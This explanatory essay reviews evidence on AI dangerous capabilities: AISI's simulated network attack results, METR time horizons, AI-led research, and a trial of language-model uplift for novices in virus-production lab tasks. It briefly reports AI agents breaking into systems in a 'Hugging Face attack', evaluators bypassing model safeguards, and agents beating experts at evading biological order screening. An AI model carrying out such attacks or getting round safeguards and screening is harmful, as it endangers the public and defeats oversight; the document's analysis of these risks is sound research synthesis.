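The Hugging Face attack was a single event, so it is little evidence of how reliably a model can carry out an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this with a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack on this network has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

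In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

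If errors compound as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, a model would need to get each step right about 96.3 per cent of the time to finish all 32 steps in 30 per cent of attempts, and 98.4 per cent of the time to finish in 60 per cent of attempts.

The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders and lacks common defensive tools. The model is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it access, but AISI says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

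The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. This is a serious problem for the cat argument, because if a model gets better at attacking computers as it gets better at writing software, it can become dangerous while still unable to put a dish in a rack.

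### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR measures progress in models' ability to work independently by their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. METR tests each model on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and estimates the length at which it would succeed half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

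A 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours does not mean that someone can hand the model two days of work and expect to get it back finished. The model would fail half the time. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, the 80 per cent horizon would be

(ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) × 16 hours ≈ 5 hours

and the 99 per cent horizon would be only about 14 minutes. Real models need not follow this rule exactly, but the required reliability always makes a large difference to how much work a model can take on.

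AISI calculates cyber time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. For METR's software tasks, AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

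These estimates are rough. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few of those times come from people who did the tasks. It also limits how much text a model may process on each task, because otherwise the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do.

### When failure is cheap

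An unreliable model can still be dangerous if it can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | more than 99.9% |

Software that works 30 per cent of the time is too unreliable for a company's accounts, but it may be good enough for an attacker, who can run ten copies and needs only one to succeed. Similarly, in the Hugging Face case, most agents failed at most of what they tried, but when one found a way in, it shared it with the others.

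The calculation changes if a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, sets off an alarm that ends the attack with probability a, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the alarm goes off is then

s ÷ (s + a)

If s is 10 per cent and there is no alarm, a patient attacker is certain to get in eventually. If a is 30 per cent, the chance falls to 25 per cent, however many attempts the attacker had planned. Good monitoring therefore protects much better against an unreliable attacker than against a reliable one. AISI's simulation leaves out a, which is the main reason its results may not carry over to well-defended networks.

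Unreliability therefore protects little against harms such as email fraud or searching public software for flaws, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker. It protects more where a mistake exposes the attacker or damages something the attacker needs, as can happen in laboratory work.

Persuasion can also do harm even when many attempts fail, because a campaign can contact many people and needs to convince only some of them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Raising donations isn't harmful in itself, but a fraudster could use the same skill. Persuasion relies on the same fluency that leads people to overrate a model's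 understanding, and it requires no understanding of the physical world.

### How much AI research models can do

AI research also happens almost entirely on computers. It matters for safety because models that could do it on their own might speed up the development of every other capability, including dangerous ones.

Developers' own figures suggest that AI systems have begun to do AI research and development. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that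 it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports less impressive results. To avoid contamination, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two good AI papers that had not yet been published, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

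This study covers only two papers, and developers have released stronger models since July. The graders might also have favoured answers that resembled their own, but they knew the questions better than any outside reviewer could. The companies' figures have larger problems. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) notes that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

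The two sets of results can be reconciled. Writing code and running experiments that someone else has specified can make up a large share of a laboratory's work, and the agents in the study did both well. They failed at the open-ended part, which the companies say people still direct. The share of code that a model writes is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to doing research alone.

Part of the difference may be that results are easier to check in computer attacks than in research. A program either runs or crashes, and an attacker can see at once whether a command has worked on a server, so an agent can discard its failures and try again. In research, an agent can draw a wrong conclusion from a sound experiment with no such signal that it has failed, and further attempts may produce more conclusions that someone still has to check.

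METR ran into this problem while investigating the Hugging Face attack. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people alone could not have completed such an investigation in six days.

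## Laboratory biology, where hands-on skill may limit the danger

An attacker who fails to break into a computer often loses almost nothing, but someone trying to make a biological weapon has to handle living material, wait days for a result, and then work out from unclear signs what went wrong. This makes biology a good test of whether the models' limits in physical work protect people. Even if a model can draw on everything written about a laboratory procedure, a novice who follows its advice may still fail.

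### Tacit skill

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A recipe can tell a baker to knead the dough until it is ready, but most people learn what ready dough feels like by kneading it. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes laboratory skill as muscle memory and sense memory that people pick up from a mentor at the bench. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) adds the many small decisions that scientists make during an experiment and leave out of their published methods.

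Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already weakened parts of this barrier. A video, for example, can show a movement that a written protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment) can't convey.

Language models passed specialists on written tests some time ago. Anthropic reports that on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably beating them within a year. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026) reports that experts averaged 22 per cent on their portions of this test, novices using language models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The novices therefore missed about half of what the models could have given them, even on a written test that required no laboratory work.

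### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models' knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

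For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they wanted, but no teacher or instructions. They had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

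The primary outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks:

| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| The core task with the most successes | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row gives no sign that the models helped, but only nine people finished. If three more participants with language models had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 9.1 per cent.

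The secondary outcomes slightly favour the models. Participants with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The difference in the last row was significant, but that analysis left out everyone who dropped out and used a test that could detect only a benefit. On that task, the language model group also finished about six days sooner.

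The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a person who gets far into a task is also counted as succeeding at every earlier step.

Some of the trial's results also count against the idea that tacit skill keeps novices out. The most successes came on a task that experts had expected to be hard because it depends on careful technique and a trained eye. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and five of them completed all three core tasks without a teacher or a language model. But this doesn't show that they could have carried out a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them.

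### What an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 means

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues went back and pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated the ratio

success rate with language models ÷ success rate with the internet alone

For a typical task of this kind, the estimated ratio was 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is in that range. If 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task using only the internet, the best estimate is that about 28 would complete it with language models, but the number could plausibly be as low as 15 or as high as 52.

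The interval includes a ratio of 1, or no effect, so the trial does not establish that the models helped. Nor does it establish that they were useless, since the same calculation gives an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. The trial is most informative about large effects, because it suggests that an average improvement of more than 2.62 times is unlikely for these models and these novices. This offers some reassurance to anyone concerned about a tenfold improvement, but a doubling remains plausible.

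The primary outcome is even less conclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. They calculate that, with the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Outside forecasters had also overestimated the novices, predicting rates of 12 and 27 per cent. One of the trial's co-authors writes in a METR post (2026) that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. They presumably expected other obstacles to remain, such as getting the materials.

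### Unskilled hands or bad advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give good reasons to doubt that the models knew what to do but the novices could not do it. They and other researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

They looked closely at one task that begins at a computer, where the participant has to choose the right materials and the right method. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had asked for the correct ones. But many had asked for several others too, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The overall success rate among the 60 is the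 product of two others:

12/60 = 29/60 × 12/29, or 20% ≈ 48% × 41%

About half of these participants failed because they started with the wrong choice, before practical skill could affect the result. If all 60 had chosen correctly and the same 41 per cent had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably a little high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Tacit skill still mattered a great deal, since 17 of the 29 who chose correctly failed at the bench or ran out of time.

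The distinction matters because better models can avoid giving bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The 2025 models also did badly on poorly written questions, which novices tend to ask.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Fluent errors are an old problem, and novices are poorly equipped to notice them. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models came to think the models less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single model, which fits Revill and Jefferson's argument better than the idea of a fixed barrier.

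### Evidence from AISI

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is more worrying than the trial, but its evidence is of a different kind. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol when they used leading models rather than the internet alone.

Odds are not the same as probability. If 20 per cent of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol (an invented figure), the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.7 would give a probability of about 54 per cent. That would be a large improvement, but in written protocols rather than laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, also on tasks done entirely at a computer.

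AISI also reports that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. It gives no success rate or comparison group, and some novices in the trial succeeded without a model, so this shows that success is possible but not that the model caused it. AISI adds that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in one of their tasks and did not find it. Even where the pattern exists, it may arise because keener participants both ask more questions and work harder.

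Repeating the trial with current models would settle much of this, but no one appears to have published such a repeat. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running, according to METR's post. Its author would like to see such trials about twice a year and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them, not the cost, which was $1.9 million.

### How developers judge their own models

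In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. This threshold is deliberately low, since a company can cross it without anyone having shown that a model gives such help.

Developers could rule out the danger more easily when their models scored worse than experts on biology tests. The models now score better, so the tests no longer clearly rule it out. But the laboratory trial showed that better scores don't clearly establish the danger either.

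In a more recent study, the AI company Reflection asked novices to write a plan for a dangerous piece of biological work using either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, which was already available (*Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026). Those with Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average and those with Beam scored 0.4. Reflection wanted to know how much Beam would add to the existing risk, and the answer seems to be very little. The result does not show that Kimi K3 is safe. The company says that the sample was small, that the result is not statistically significant and that no one tried the plans in a laboratory. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but they are at an early stage.

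These are all self-assessments. The company chooses the test, decides what result would count as dangerous, and has a product to release. AISI, an outside evaluator, has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but bypassing them for biological requests took its experts 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. For models that anyone can download, users can cheaply remove the safeguards. The 2025 trial ran without filters, so it is a fair guide to what a determined user might get from such a model, but not to what an ordinary customer would get from a well-protected one.

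### When a machine supplies the hands

Laboratory automation could remove much of the need for practical skill. The general-purpose robots that struggle with dishes have to work in any kitchen, whereas a laboratory robot handles standard containers in fixed positions. Its engineers have already worked out how it should handle them, so a language model only has to write the instructions.

Models can do this at least sometimes. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that one wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments for the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply, and the cost fell to $422 a gram from a previous best of $698.

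People still chose the goal, set the limits and decided where to use GPT-5. The biggest improvement came when they gave the model internet access and data tools. But they improved the ingredients at the same time, so no one can say how much the model contributed.

Someone also has to decide what to do when an experiment fails. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 40 per cent of the marking criteria, though these reflect what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed. Without the hints they often failed to use it, as chatbots did with the car-wash question.

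For now, few laboratories see much benefit from AI. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1 per cent saw it doing so in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) reports a similar finding from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

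The bigger change may be in who can use a laboratory. R&D World reports that Ginkgo now lets scientists submit a protocol in plain language and get an immediate price for running it on the company's machines. Customers of such a service do not need hands-on laboratory skill. In the trial's terms, automation could raise the 41 per cent while better models raise the 48 per cent, and the two gains would multiply.

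A novice who lacks the skill to do the work alone could order it from an automated laboratory, but only if the company agrees. The safeguard then depends on whether the company checks who is asking and what the work is for. It is uncertain how well such checks would work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that AI agents have already outperformed the median expert on a benchmark task about evading the screening of orders. A group that owned its own machines would not face these checks at all.
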